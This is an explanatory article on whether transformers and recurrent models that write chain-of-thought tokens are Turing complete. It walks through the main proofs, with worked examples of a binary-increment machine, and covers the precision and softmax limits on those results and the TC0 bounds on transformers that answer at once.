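# Turing completeness of transformers and recurrent models that write extra tokens, and what the tokens cost

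## Background: Turing machines, and how a language model writes one token after another

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, add a symbol to that vocabulary to mark the end of the text. To generate text, a computer picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process each token with direct access to every earlier one. Recurrent models, the main alternative, carry forward only a fixed-size summary of the earlier text.

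What a language model can compute depends largely on whether it must answer at once or may first write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and condition on them. A transformer that must answer at once can solve only a narrow class of problems. With a chain of thought of unlimited length, and under certain assumptions about memory and numerical precision, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A recurrent model gains less from a chain of thought because its memory does not grow as it writes. In both kinds of model, each extra token requires another pass through the network.

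### Turing machines

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936 to settle a question in logic: could a mechanical procedure decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether the statement is derivable? He first needed an exact definition of "mechanical procedure". The device he proposed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* presents it, has very few parts. There is an endless tape, divided into cells that hold one symbol each. A head sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a transition rule maps the current state and the symbol under the head to three things: a symbol to write, a move of one cell left or right, and a next state. In symbols, with Q for the set of states and Γ for the set of tape symbols,

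δ : Q × Γ → Γ × {L, R} × Q.

When the rule has no entry for the current state and symbol, the machine halts.

An online simulator from the Open Logic Project includes a small machine that adds one to a binary number. It has three states, named "right", "carry" and "done", and this is its whole program:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | keep 0, move right, stay in "right" | keep 1, move right, stay in "right" | keep the blank, move left, go to "carry" |
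| carry | write 1, move left, go to "done" | write 0, move left, stay in "carry" | write 1, move left, go to "done" |
| done | halt | halt | halt |

The method is the one children learn for decimal numbers. Go to the last digit, turn each 1 into 0 while carrying, and write a 1 in the first place that has room for it. On the input 011, which is three, with the head starting on the leftmost digit, the run takes seven steps:

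| Step | State | Read | Write | Move | Next state | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | right | right | 011 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 1 | right | right | 011 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 | right | right | 011 |
| 4 | right | blank | blank | left | carry | 011 |
| 5 | carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry | 010 |
| 6 | carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry | 000 |
| 7 | carry | 0 | 1 | left | done | 100 |

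The result, 100, is four in binary. The machine moves right three times, turns around at the blank, carries twice and writes the final digit. It holds very little outside the tape. At step 6, the only trace of the earlier steps, apart from the digits and the position of the head, is the current state, "carry".

The time t of a run is the number of steps it takes, here 7. Its space s is the number of tape cells it uses, here 4 (three digits and the blank at the right-hand end). Both usually depend on the input length n. The increment machine needs at most 2n + 2 steps and n + 2 cells. It needs that many when every digit is a 1, because the number then grows by a digit.

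### Unlimited time and unlimited memory

Turing's definition contains two idealisations. The tape never runs out, and a function counts as computable if some machine produces the answer, however long that takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that both are there so that no function fails to count merely because time or memory ran short. For language models, one idealisation can hold without the other.

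A Turing machine's head reaches at most one new cell per step, so a run of t steps uses at most t + 1 cells. Memory also limits the length of a halting run, but far more loosely. A machine with q states and g tape symbols that stays within s cells has at most q · s · g^s configurations, where a configuration is the state, the head position and the contents of the cells. The rule is deterministic, so a machine that returns to an earlier configuration repeats the same steps forever. Any run that halts must therefore do so within q · s · g^s steps, and allowing more time doesn't help unless the machine also gets more memory. With three states, three symbols and four cells, the limit is 3 · 4 · 81 = 972 steps.

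A system is Turing complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, given enough steps and memory. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, give a more exact definition for a collection of devices. They call the collection Turing complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, it contains a device that computes the same function. That one device must handle inputs of every length, as a Turing machine does. To show that a system is Turing complete, it is enough to show that it can simulate the universal machine Turing designed, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it step by step.

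Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. If it is right, a language model cannot compute anything a Turing machine cannot, however many intermediate tokens it writes. For example, Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol, so no language model can either. Turing completeness also implies nothing about speed, since a system that needs a billion steps to imitate one step of a Turing machine still qualifies.

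### One decoding step

A decoding step is one pass through the model that produces one new token. A transformer begins the step by turning each of its n input tokens into a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write the embedding as a sum of two parts, one that depends on the token and one that depends on its position. Without the second part, the same token at positions 3 and 300 would start with the same vector.

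The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query at position i encodes what that position needs, the key at position j encodes what position j can be matched on, and the value at j is the content it passes along if the match is good. The score of the pair is the inner product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their length:

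score(i, j) = (query_i · key_j) / √d.

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values. With three positions and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first position gets about 79 per cent of the weight and the others just under 11 per cent each. With scores of 20, 0 and 0, the first gets almost all of it.

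Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the best-scoring position, or splits it equally among those that tie. Attention then behaves like a lookup, which the simulation needs to read a given tape cell. Real models use softmax attention, which always gives a little weight to the wrong positions.

The second part of a layer, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies the result by another matrix. Such a network can easily implement a small table of rules, such as the one for the increment machine. Both parts of the layer add their results to the existing vector, so later layers can still use what earlier layers computed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.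 The proofs usually assume greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the process is deterministic.

In a text-writing transformer, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions. Appending a token therefore leaves the vectors of the older tokens unchanged, so the computer can store their keys and values and reread them at every later step. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with each token.

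A recurrent model handles the past differently. It keeps a state h of fixed size and updates it once per token:

h_i = F(h_{i−1}, x_i), next token = G(h_i),

where x_i is the vector of the i-th token and F and G are learned functions that stay the same throughout. Once F has used a token, the token is gone, except for whatever trace it left in h. State space models such as Mamba, a design that competes with transformers on long texts, belong to this family. Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer.

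### The loop

Nothing so far depends on the model running more than once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the repetition in two lines. Let f be the function that the model computes from a text to its next token, and let a dot mean "append". Then

f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

The model reads x and writes a token, then reads x followed by that token and writes another, and so on for T tokens. Seven such tokens could record the whole increment run, one per step, each containing the state entered, the symbol written and the move. For example, the fifth would be "carry, 0, left".

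The loop lets a transformer do more computation in sequence. A single decoding step does more arithmetic on a long text than on a short one, because there are more positions to compare, but the extra arithmetic runs in parallel. The number of operations that must wait for one another depends on the number of layers, which is fixed. If a network with 100 layers answers at once, a result can pass through at most 100 layers, however long the question is. If the same network, with the same weights, first writes 10,000 tokens, each of which feeds into the next, the final answer can depend on a chain of about a million layer computations.

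*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) replaces the transformer with one artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the tokens so far and outputs 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. By repeatedly reading its own output, with the same weights at every step, this neuron can reproduce any circuit of s such threshold gates in a number of steps proportional to s². Circuits can imitate Turing machines for a limited time, so the neuron can too. An earlier construction by Eran Malach allowed different weights at every step, which makes the task much easier and does not match how language models work. In the new result, the neuron needs more weights for longer inputs and longer runs, so the construction is a series of neurons of increasing size, and the input needs some fixed preparation. The result still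 makes a strong case that most of the computational power comes from the loop rather than from the network inside it.

Writing more tokens gives both transformers and recurrent models more steps of computation, but it gives only transformers more memory. A transformer can reread every token it has written, so T tokens of chain of thought add T places to store information. In this respect the text works like a Turing machine's tape. A recurrent model's state stays the same size however many tokens it writes.

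Real transformers fall short of this ideal because each can attend only to the most recent tokens, a stretch called its context window. Text that drops out of the window is lost unless another mechanism brings it back.

### Five classes of problems

Results about chains of thought usually compare the problems a model can solve with a complexity class, which is a set of problems that some limited kind of computer can solve. Two of the classes below are defined using circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to the number of operations that have to happen in sequence. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a separate circuit for each input length n, and one simple procedure builds all of these circuits.

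- TC0 holds the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" over any number of inputs; multiplying two n-digit numbers is one of them.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n but restricts each gate to two inputs, and one of its hardest problems is to follow a ball under five cups through a long list of swaps.
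- L holds the problems that a Turing machine can solve with a work tape of only about log n cells, such as deciding whether two towns are connected in a network of two-way roads.
- P holds the problems solvable in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules and facts is free of contradiction.
- PSPACE limits the tape to polynomial length and leaves the time open, which is enough to work out who wins from any position of the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

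Each class contains the ones before it. In the usual mathematical models, transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in TC0. This is a real limitation only if the larger classes contain problems outside TC0. Almost everyone in the field believes they do, but a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, published in August 2026, lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question. Claims that a transformer cannot solve a problem without a chain of thought therefore often rest on the unstated assumption that two classes that look very different are not equal.

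### Precision, and machines with a fixed number of bits

Precision is the number of bits that a model uses for each number inside it. Changing the precision can make a theorem about the model false.

A device with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible settings, and its next setting depends only on the current one and the next input symbol. This makes it a finite automaton, which is defined by a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that maps a state and a symbol to the next state. Two states are enough to check whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s, however long the string. But there are tasks that look easy and that a finite automaton cannot do, such as checking whether a text consists of some string, a separator and then the same string again. There are 2^(b+1) strings of b + 1 bits and only 2^b settings, so two different strings must leave the device in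 the same setting when the separator arrives. From then on it responds identically to both, so it will give the wrong answer for one of them. Cui and colleagues list this task among those that no finite automaton can perform, along with recognising palindromes and checking a sum in binary.

A recurrent model with a fixed-size state and fixed precision is a finite-state machine. Writing more tokens after it has read the input does not change this, because a greedy decoder with b bits of state and a vocabulary of V tokens can pass through at most V · 2^b combinations of state and last token before its output begins to repeat. In practice, 2^b is so large that the repetition may never occur. Losing information about a long input can cause problems much sooner.

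The matter is less clear-cut for transformers, because the text they reread keeps growing. But fixed-precision numbers limit them even when they can read the whole text. If a position spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, each gets a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at low precision once n is large. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single fixed-precision transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. In the proof, the rounded position codes start to repeat on long inputs, and small attention weights round to zero. Many proofs avoid the problem by letting the precision grow with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal allow c · log(n + T) bits for some constant c, just enough to number the positions and average over them. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, this grows slowly, from about 10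 bits for a thousand tokens to about 20 for a million.

Cui and colleagues argue that if the precision or the context window increases with the input, the proof concerns a family of transformers, one for each input length, much like a family of circuits, and does not establish Turing completeness for any single member. One could reply that every physical computer has finite memory too, so a laptop is strictly speaking a finite automaton, yet people still treat it as a general-purpose computer. This reply works for the length of the text, which resembles a tape, but less well for precision. In a Turing machine only the tape grows while the rules stay fixed, whereas higher precision changes the machinery that reads the tape. A claim that transformers are Turing complete should therefore specify what may grow, and how fast.

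### What the weights could do and what training finds

These results concern expressivity, which is what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. People who prove such results usually choose the weights by hand. Training instead adjusts the weights in small steps to fit examples, and it may never come near the setting in the proof.

If no setting of the weights solves a problem, training can't find one, so a proof of impossibility also applies to trained models that meet its assumptions. A proof that some setting solves the problem doesn't guarantee that training will find it, as Merrill and Sabharwal note about their own construction.

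Magen and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn the single neuron from examples that contain the complete chain of thought. If the examples contain only questions and final answers, no efficient algorithm can do so in general, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which cryptography depends). The neuron can express the same computations in both cases, so the difference comes from the training data. As an illustration, they recorded every intermediate value inside an image classifier as it sorted small photographs into ten categories, then used those records to train a single neuron of a kind that outputs real numbers. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99 per cent of new images. The records contained every step of the classifier's work, which most training text does not.

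## The proof that a transformer can run any program, one token per step

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) gave the first proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gives a fuller version. The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) mark the common shorthand "transformers are Turing complete" as "too informal" and add the conditions: the transformer uses hard attention that averages over ties, has information about positions, and may write intermediate steps.

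### Rebuilding the tape from a list of changes

A Turing machine overwrites its tape, whereas a transformer can only add to the end of its text. It could write out the whole tape after every step, but a run of t steps on s cells would then take about t · s tokens. The network built by Pérez and colleagues needs far fewer tokens because it records only what happens at each step and works out a cell's contents when it has to read that cell. It can do this because the head's current cell is the starting cell plus the sum of all moves so far, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. The symbol in that cell is whatever the machine last wrote there, or the input symbol if it has not written there yet.

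The network has an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and a decoder, which produces one output per step of the machine. Without information about positions, the network would be very weak, because attention in the encoder computes weighted averages and would give the same result for any two inputs with the same proportions of symbols. It could not distinguish aabb from aaabbb, for example, so it could not determine whether the number of a's is even.

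Pérez and colleagues fix this by adding three numbers to the vector at position i, namely i, 1/i and 1/i². Real transformers do not use this encoding, but each of the numbers has a clear purpose in the proof. The first, i, lets the decoder fetch an input symbol by its position. The second is there because attention computes averages rather than sums. Position i can obtain the average of the moves so far, which is c_i/i if c_i is the head's cell, and position j can obtain c_j/j. These fractions are hard to compare because their denominators differ. Multiplying crosswise with 1/i and 1/j gives

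(c_i/i) · (1/j) − (1/i) · (c_j/j) = (c_i − c_j)/(i · j),

which is zero exactly when the two cells are the same. Their attention picks the position where the inner product is closest to zero, so it finds a step at which the machine visited the right cell. The third number, 1/i², adds a term of 1/(3i²j²) to this expression. Among several visits to the same cell, the term is smallest for the latest, so attention picks the most recent write.

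The network is small, with one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For a machine with three states and three tape symbols, each vector holds 29 numbers. As the run gets longer, only the number of digits in those numbers grows. At fixed precision, the network would have only finitely many position codes. Adding them would be equivalent to using a larger alphabet, so the problem with strings like aabb and aaabbb would return. Pérez and colleagues conclude that their network is not Turing complete at fixed precision.

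In *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020), Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal instead showed that a transformer can imitate a recurrent network. They then relied on Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's theorem from the 1990s that recurrent networks are Turing complete if their numbers can have unlimited digits. The older proof stores a whole string of bits in one number between 0 and 1. In base 4, it writes a 3 for each 1 and a 1 for each 0, so 100110 becomes 0.311331, or about 0.843 in decimal. To read the first bit, the network computes 4x − 2, then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Here 4x − 2 is about 1.37, so the network reads a 1. To remove this 1, it computes 4x − 3, which leaves about 0.372, the code for 00110. Two such numbers can serve as a Turing machine's tape, one for the symbols to the left of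 the head and one for the rest. When the head moves, the network takes a symbol off one number and puts it on the other.

The weakness of this route is that it requires very high precision. Each symbol takes two bits, so a tape of 1,000 cells needs about 2,000 bits, while practical models use 16 or 32 bits per number and sometimes fewer. The transformer also passes vectors of numbers from step to step instead of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Pérez and colleagues spread the tape over many outputs, so the numbers inside their network need only enough digits to identify a position.

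### The construction for models that only decode

Most current language models have no separate encoder. Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the method to these models and removed the unusual position encoding. They proved that for every Turing machine M there is a transformer that simulates t steps of M in t tokens and then writes M's output, one token per symbol. The transformer's width and number of layers depend on M but not on the length of the input or the run. If M is a universal machine, a single transformer can run any program suitably encoded in its input.

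Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. The transformer produces the next one in four stages.

1. Attention spreads its weight evenly over the earlier tokens and averages their moves, which gives the head's position divided by the number of tokens.
2. A second attention lookup searches for the latest token that recorded a write at the head's cell, and copies the symbol. If no token did, the symbol comes from the input, or is a blank if the cell lies outside the input.
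3. A feed-forward layer applies the transition rule to that symbol and the current state, which it takes from the latest token.
4. The output layer turns the result into the next token.

The third stage is the easiest to build. In the version by Pérez and colleagues, the feed-forward layer has one unit for every pair of state and symbol. Each unit adds 1 if the machine is in that unit's state and 1 if the head reads that unit's symbol, then subtracts 1, so the result is positive only when both match. A matrix then converts the active unit into the matching entry of the rule table. The increment machine, with three states and three symbols, needs nine units.

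The following table shows that machine running on 011, with the cells numbered from the leftmost digit. The last column contains the seven tokens, and the columns before it show what the transformer has to work out for each one.

| Step | Sum of earlier moves | Head at cell | Last write at that cell | Symbol read | Token written (new state, symbol, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none, so use the input | 0 | right, 0, right |
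| 2 | +1 | 2 | none, so use the input | 1 | right, 1, right |
| 3 | +2 | 3 | none, so use the input | 1 | right, 1, right |
| 4 | +3 | 4 | none, and outside the input | blank | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | +2 | 3 | step 3 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | +1 | 2 | step 2 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | step 1 | 0 | done, 1, left |

Before step 5, the head has moved right three times and left once. These moves sum to +2, so the head is at cell 3. The third token records the latest write to that cell, which was a 1. The fourth token gives the current state, "carry". The rule for reading a 1 in that state is to write 0, move left and stay in "carry", and the transformer writes this as the fifth token.

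No single token contains the whole tape, but the tape can be recovered from the last write to each cell. Here the last writes to cells 1, 2 and 3 were 1, 0 and 0, so the answer is 100. When the machine halts, the transformer writes out the result using the same kind of lookup, moving one cell to the right for each symbol.

For simplicity, the table puts everything on one tape. Merrill and Sabharwal allow several and keep the input on a separate read-only tape with its own lookup. The extra tapes matter for speed, because a one-tape machine can need quadratically more steps for the same job.

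### The layer-norm hash

In the second stage, attention has to match different averages that stand for the same cell. At step 3 there are two earlier moves, so the average is 2/2. At step 5 there are four, so the average for the same cell is 2/4. Pérez and colleagues solved the same problem with their position encoding.

Merrill and Sabharwal first obtain the denominators by giving the special marker at the start of the text the value 1 and every other token the value 0. Attention spread evenly over i tokens then returns 1/i. No position encoding is necessary, because each position attends only to earlier ones, so the average depends on how many there are.

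The numerator and denominator then go into what they call the layer-norm hash:

φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

Layer norm is a standard operation in transformers that keeps the numbers in a vector from growing too large. In the version used here, it subtracts the mean of the entries and divides the vector by its length. The four entries x, y, −x and −y already have a mean of zero, so only the division has any effect. If both inputs have the same denominator i, it cancels:

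φ(x/i, 1/i) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2) = φ(x, 1).

In the example, step 5 has the pair (2/4, 1/4) and step 3 has the pair (2/2, 1/2). The hash turns both into the same vector, roughly (0.63, 0.32, −0.63, −0.32), so the transformer never has to compute the number 2 itself. This matters because layer norm prevents a real transformer from storing a number that grows without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal object to the earlier position encoding because it relies on such a number.

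For the hashes of two numbers q and k, the inner product that serves as the attention score is

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

The result is 1 if q = k and less than 1 otherwise, because (q² + 1)(k² + 1) exceeds (qk + 1)² by exactly (q − k)², which makes the denominator larger than the numerator unless q = k. Geometrically, each number q corresponds to the direction from the origin to the point (q, 1), and the inner product is the cosine of the angle between two such directions, so it reaches 1 only when they coincide. For q = 2, the keys for 0, 1, 2 and 3 score about 0.447, 0.949, 1 and 0.990. Hard attention gives all its weight to the highest score, so it picks the exact match even though the key for 3 scores almost as high.

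A machine may write to the same cell many times, in which case several tokens score 1. For example, if the increment machine came back to cell 3 after step 7, the tokens from steps 3 and 5 would tie, and only the later one has the right symbol. The construction breaks ties by subtracting a small penalty from each score. The penalty shrinks for later tokens and is never large enough to let a token for the wrong cell outscore one for the right cell.

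The lookup must also handle a cell that the head has never visited, such as cell 4 at step 4, because attention returns a result even when nothing matches. The lookup therefore also copies the hash of the cell it found, and a feed-forward layer compares this with the hash of the target cell. If they differ, the target cell is new and its symbol is a blank. The test works even when attention averages several wrong cells, because the head moves one cell at a time. A new cell therefore always lies just beyond all the visited ones, and an average of their hashes never equals its hash.

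### What the assumptions do

The proof uses hard attention both to find the head, which requires giving exactly equal weight to all the earlier moves, and to read a cell, which requires giving all the weight to one token. Hard attention that splits its weight among ties, which Merrill and Sabharwal call saturated attention, can do both.

The proof also assumes strict causal masking, under which a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. Standard transformers let a position attend to itself, which would make the second lookup fail. The query and key at each position describe the same cell, so the current position would always be its own best and latest match, and attention would return it instead of the last write.

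The proof also changes where layer norm applies. Many current transformers normalise the whole vector before each part of a layer, which is called pre-norm. The hash has to normalise four numbers on their own, because otherwise their scale would depend on the rest of the vector. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore let the network use a matrix to select part of the vector before normalising it, which they call projected pre-norm. They credit David Chiang, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, with noticing that an earlier version of their definition did not match standard transformers. The change is small, but strictly speaking the theorem covers a model that nobody has trained at scale.

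The assumption about precision is the most demanding. The number of bits grows in proportion to log(n + T), but the constant factor matters. The hashes of neighbouring cells i and i − 1 have an inner product of about 1 − 1/(2i⁴), which at cell 1,000 is only 5 × 10⁻¹³ short of a perfect match. To distinguish them, the network needs roughly 4 · log₂ i bits, or about 40 for a thousand cells and 80 for a million. The theorem also covers only runs of length at most polynomial in n. Pérez and colleagues, who allow unlimited precision, have no such restriction.

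Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculated where the hash fails in ordinary number formats. They rounded the hash vectors and looked for the first cell whose hash matches a neighbour's hash better than it matches itself.

| Number format | First cell that the lookup confuses with its neighbour |
|---|---|
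| bfloat16 (16 bits, common in training) | 7 |
| Standard 16-bit | 8 |
| Standard 32-bit | 61 |
| Standard 64-bit | 7,875 |

On real hardware, the original construction would work for only a few cells. The theorem still holds because it allows the precision to grow, but this limit makes it unlikely that trained models track positions this way.

### Softmax attention

In real models, the small weights that softmax gives to the wrong positions add up over a long text. Suppose the right position scores 5 points more than each of 1,000 others. Each of the others gets less than a hundredth of the right one's weight, but together they get about 87 per cent of the total. A lookup that returns mostly wrong symbols is useless for simulating a machine, so it was not obvious that the theorem would hold for softmax transformers.

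In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers with softmax attention can run any program. Their proof uses counting instead of lookups. Softmax attention computes an exact average when all scores are equal, and averages are enough for counting, so the proof simulates counter machines, which Marvin Minsky studied in the 1960s. A counter machine has a few counters instead of a tape. At each step it checks which counters are zero and adds a fixed positive or negative amount to each. Three counters are enough to compute anything a Turing machine can.

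In the simulation, each token names the rule the machine has just applied. The transformer finds a counter's value by counting how often each rule occurs in the text, multiplying each count by the amount that rule adds, and summing the results. For example, a machine that checks whether a text contains an even number of a's can set its counter to the number of a's and keep subtracting two. With six a's, the transformer writes "subtract two" three times, finds that the counter is at zero, and accepts. With five, the counter goes from 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the machine rejects the text.

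But counting alone cannot distinguish ab from ba. Jiang and colleagues prove that without position information their transformers cannot recognise palindromes, even with an unlimited chain of thought. They therefore add a relative position encoding, which changes the attention score for a pair of positions by an amount that depends only on the two position numbers. Their encoding is the same for every Turing machine and relies on binary digits. The transformer writes dummy tokens until the binary digits of the text's length encode where the first letter of the alphabet occurs in the input. It then does the same for each further letter. The resulting lengths become the starting values of the counters.

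This keeps the size of the network fixed but takes a very large number of tokens. To spell out the positions in an input of n letters, the text must grow to at least 2^(n+1) tokens. For 20 letters, that is more than two million tokens before the simulation begins. The simulation is also slow, because a counter machine has to store a tape as one large number and double or halve it to move the head by one cell. If the counter changes by fixed amounts, each move may take on the order of 2^s steps for a tape of s binary cells, or about a trillion when s is 40. Jiang and colleagues leave efficiency to future work. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that the Jiang method takes a number of tokens exponential in t, and bits per number in proportion to t.

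Other idealisations in the proof are that the attention scores grow with log n, so attention gets sharper as the text gets longer, and that some units in the feed-forward layers jump straight from 0 to 1. In return, Jiang and colleagues get a result about learning, which the hard-attention proofs lack. They show that an idealised learning procedure that prefers simple transformers finds a solution that works at every length once the training examples are long enough.

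They tested this by training small transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. They trained on inputs of length up to 100 and tested on lengths up to 300. With numbers in unary notation (five as aaaaa) and no position encoding, accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent at all lengths. With numbers in binary, accuracy was 100 per cent with the relative encoding. Without it, accuracy on binary numbers ranged from 64 to 95 per cent at the training lengths and fell below 1 per cent on longer inputs. These results fit the theory closely, but the models learned to imitate counter machines built for each task, so the tests do not show that a transformer could learn the slow general simulation.

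Brösamle and Eckstein took the more direct approach of making lookups work with softmax. If β is the gap between the best score and the next best, the total difference between softmax weights and hard-attention weights over n positions is at most

2n · e^(−β).

Multiplying the query and key matrices each by a constant c multiplies the gap between scores by c², which can in principle make softmax as sharp as necessary. But the layer-norm hash produces very small gaps. At cell 1,000, the scores would have to grow by a factor of more than ten trillion, and this factor would increase with the length of the text.

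They solve this by writing positions in binary, with +1 and −1 as the digits. The inner product of a query and a key of r digits is r if they match and at most r − 2 if they differ in any digit. The gap is at least 2 before the usual scaling, however long the text is. For a text of 65,536 tokens, multiplying the matrices by about 13 is enough.

Every value that passes between layers in this construction is −1, 0 or 1. An extra feed-forward layer after each attention layer can therefore correct small errors by moving any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number. This makes the construction robust to errors from both rounding and softmax. The same correction would not be practical for the layer-norm hash, because its values come from a set that grows with the text, so the extra layer would have to grow too.

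Binary positions require a wider and deeper transformer. The vectors need about log t entries for the digits. The transformer can no longer find the head by averaging, so after every r steps it writes the head's position into the text in binary, and later layers add the moves made since then one at a time. To find the latest write at a cell, it uses a binary search that finds one digit of the answer per layer. Both procedures need a number of layers proportional to log t. The number of tokens stays proportional to t, because every r steps add only r bookkeeping tokens. For a machine limited to t steps, with an input no longer than t, the text never exceeds 6t + 4 tokens.

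Brösamle and Eckstein also wrote a compiler that turns Turing machines into transformers of this kind, and tested its output on random machines. They then worked out what would fit into a network with the dimensions of GPT-3, which has 96 layers. With bfloat16 numbers throughout, such a network could handle a text of 65,536 tokens and simulate at least about 8,000 steps. If the attention weights are exact, half as many layers are enough, and the limit rises to roughly half a billion steps. The feed-forward layers have room for a machine with three tapes, ten symbols and 49 states.

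The table compares the constructions, leaving out constant factors. Most of the precision entries for the older proofs are estimates by Brösamle and Eckstein, since few of those proofs treat rounding explicitly.

| Construction | Attention | Outputs for t steps | Layers and width | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | t | fixed | log t |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | hard | t (vectors, not tokens) | fixed | s |
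| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | t | fixed | log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | exponential in t | fixed | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | t | log t | log log t |

No construction in the table combines softmax attention, a network of fixed size and a number of tokens proportional to t. Brösamle and Eckstein's comes closest to real models, but each of its networks has a maximum number of steps, and a longer run needs a larger network. Cui, Wei and He's strict definition of Turing completeness requires one device for inputs of every length, so none of these networks meets it. Jiang and colleagues' construction uses one set of weights for all inputs, but it needs too many tokens for any practical use.

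The proofs also suggest different remedies for a model that fails on long chains of thought. Higher precision should help if the model works like the layer-norm hash, and more layers should help if it works like the binary construction. Brösamle and Eckstein compared the two by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles with a standard search procedure, writing out every step. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on long puzzles well before they reached that length. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, while adding two layers nearly eliminated the errors. Training the six-layer model for two and a half times as long also helped, but only on the shorter puzzles. These results favour the binary construction as a guide to what trained models need, though they come from one task and one procedure.

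## Proofs of what a given number of tokens can and cannot compute

A transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing about t tokens. To find the limits of a transformer that writes fewer tokens, or none, researchers simulate it with a circuit or a Turing machine whose limits are known. The transformer cannot solve any problem that the circuit or Turing machine cannot solve.

### No extra tokens

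A transformer that answers without writing extra tokens can solve only problems in TC0, if its numbers have O(log n) bits for an input of n tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the usual argument, which replaces the network with a circuit one layer at a time. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the feed-forward network and each attention score, which is an inner product of two vectors of fixed length. The weighted average over n positions is harder, because the circuit has to add n numbers without getting deeper as n grows. A polynomial number of gates is enough for this if the circuit can use majority gates, but not if it has only "and", "or" and "not" gates. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth, and so does the whole network, because its number of layers is fixed.

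The TC0 limit matters for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose a text lists rearrangements of five cups and asks whether the cups end up in their original order. A finite automaton with 120 states, one for each possible order, can answer by updating its state once per rearrangement. David Barrington proved in 1986 that constant-depth circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into such a list, so TC0 circuits that solved the cups problem could solve everything in NC1. If the two classes differ, no single transformer can answer the question for lists of every length without first writing extra tokens. It may still handle short lists, and some automata solve easier problems, such as parity (whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s), which is in TC0.

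Transformers that use a constant number of bits per number cannot compute parity. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such transformers can solve only problems in AC0, the class solvable by TC0 circuits without majority gates. Complexity theorists showed in the 1980s that parity lies outside AC0, so this limit depends on no unproved assumption.

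Li and colleagues also accounted for the fact that computers round after every addition. Earlier proofs had used exact sums of n numbers, rounded once at the end. Rounding after each addition makes the order matter. With two significant digits, 100 + 4 + 4 comes to 100 from left to right, because 104 rounds down to 100 each time, but to 110 if the computer adds the fours first. The TC0 ceiling still holds with this kind of rounding if the numbers have a fixed number of digits after the point.

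### Limits on time and memory

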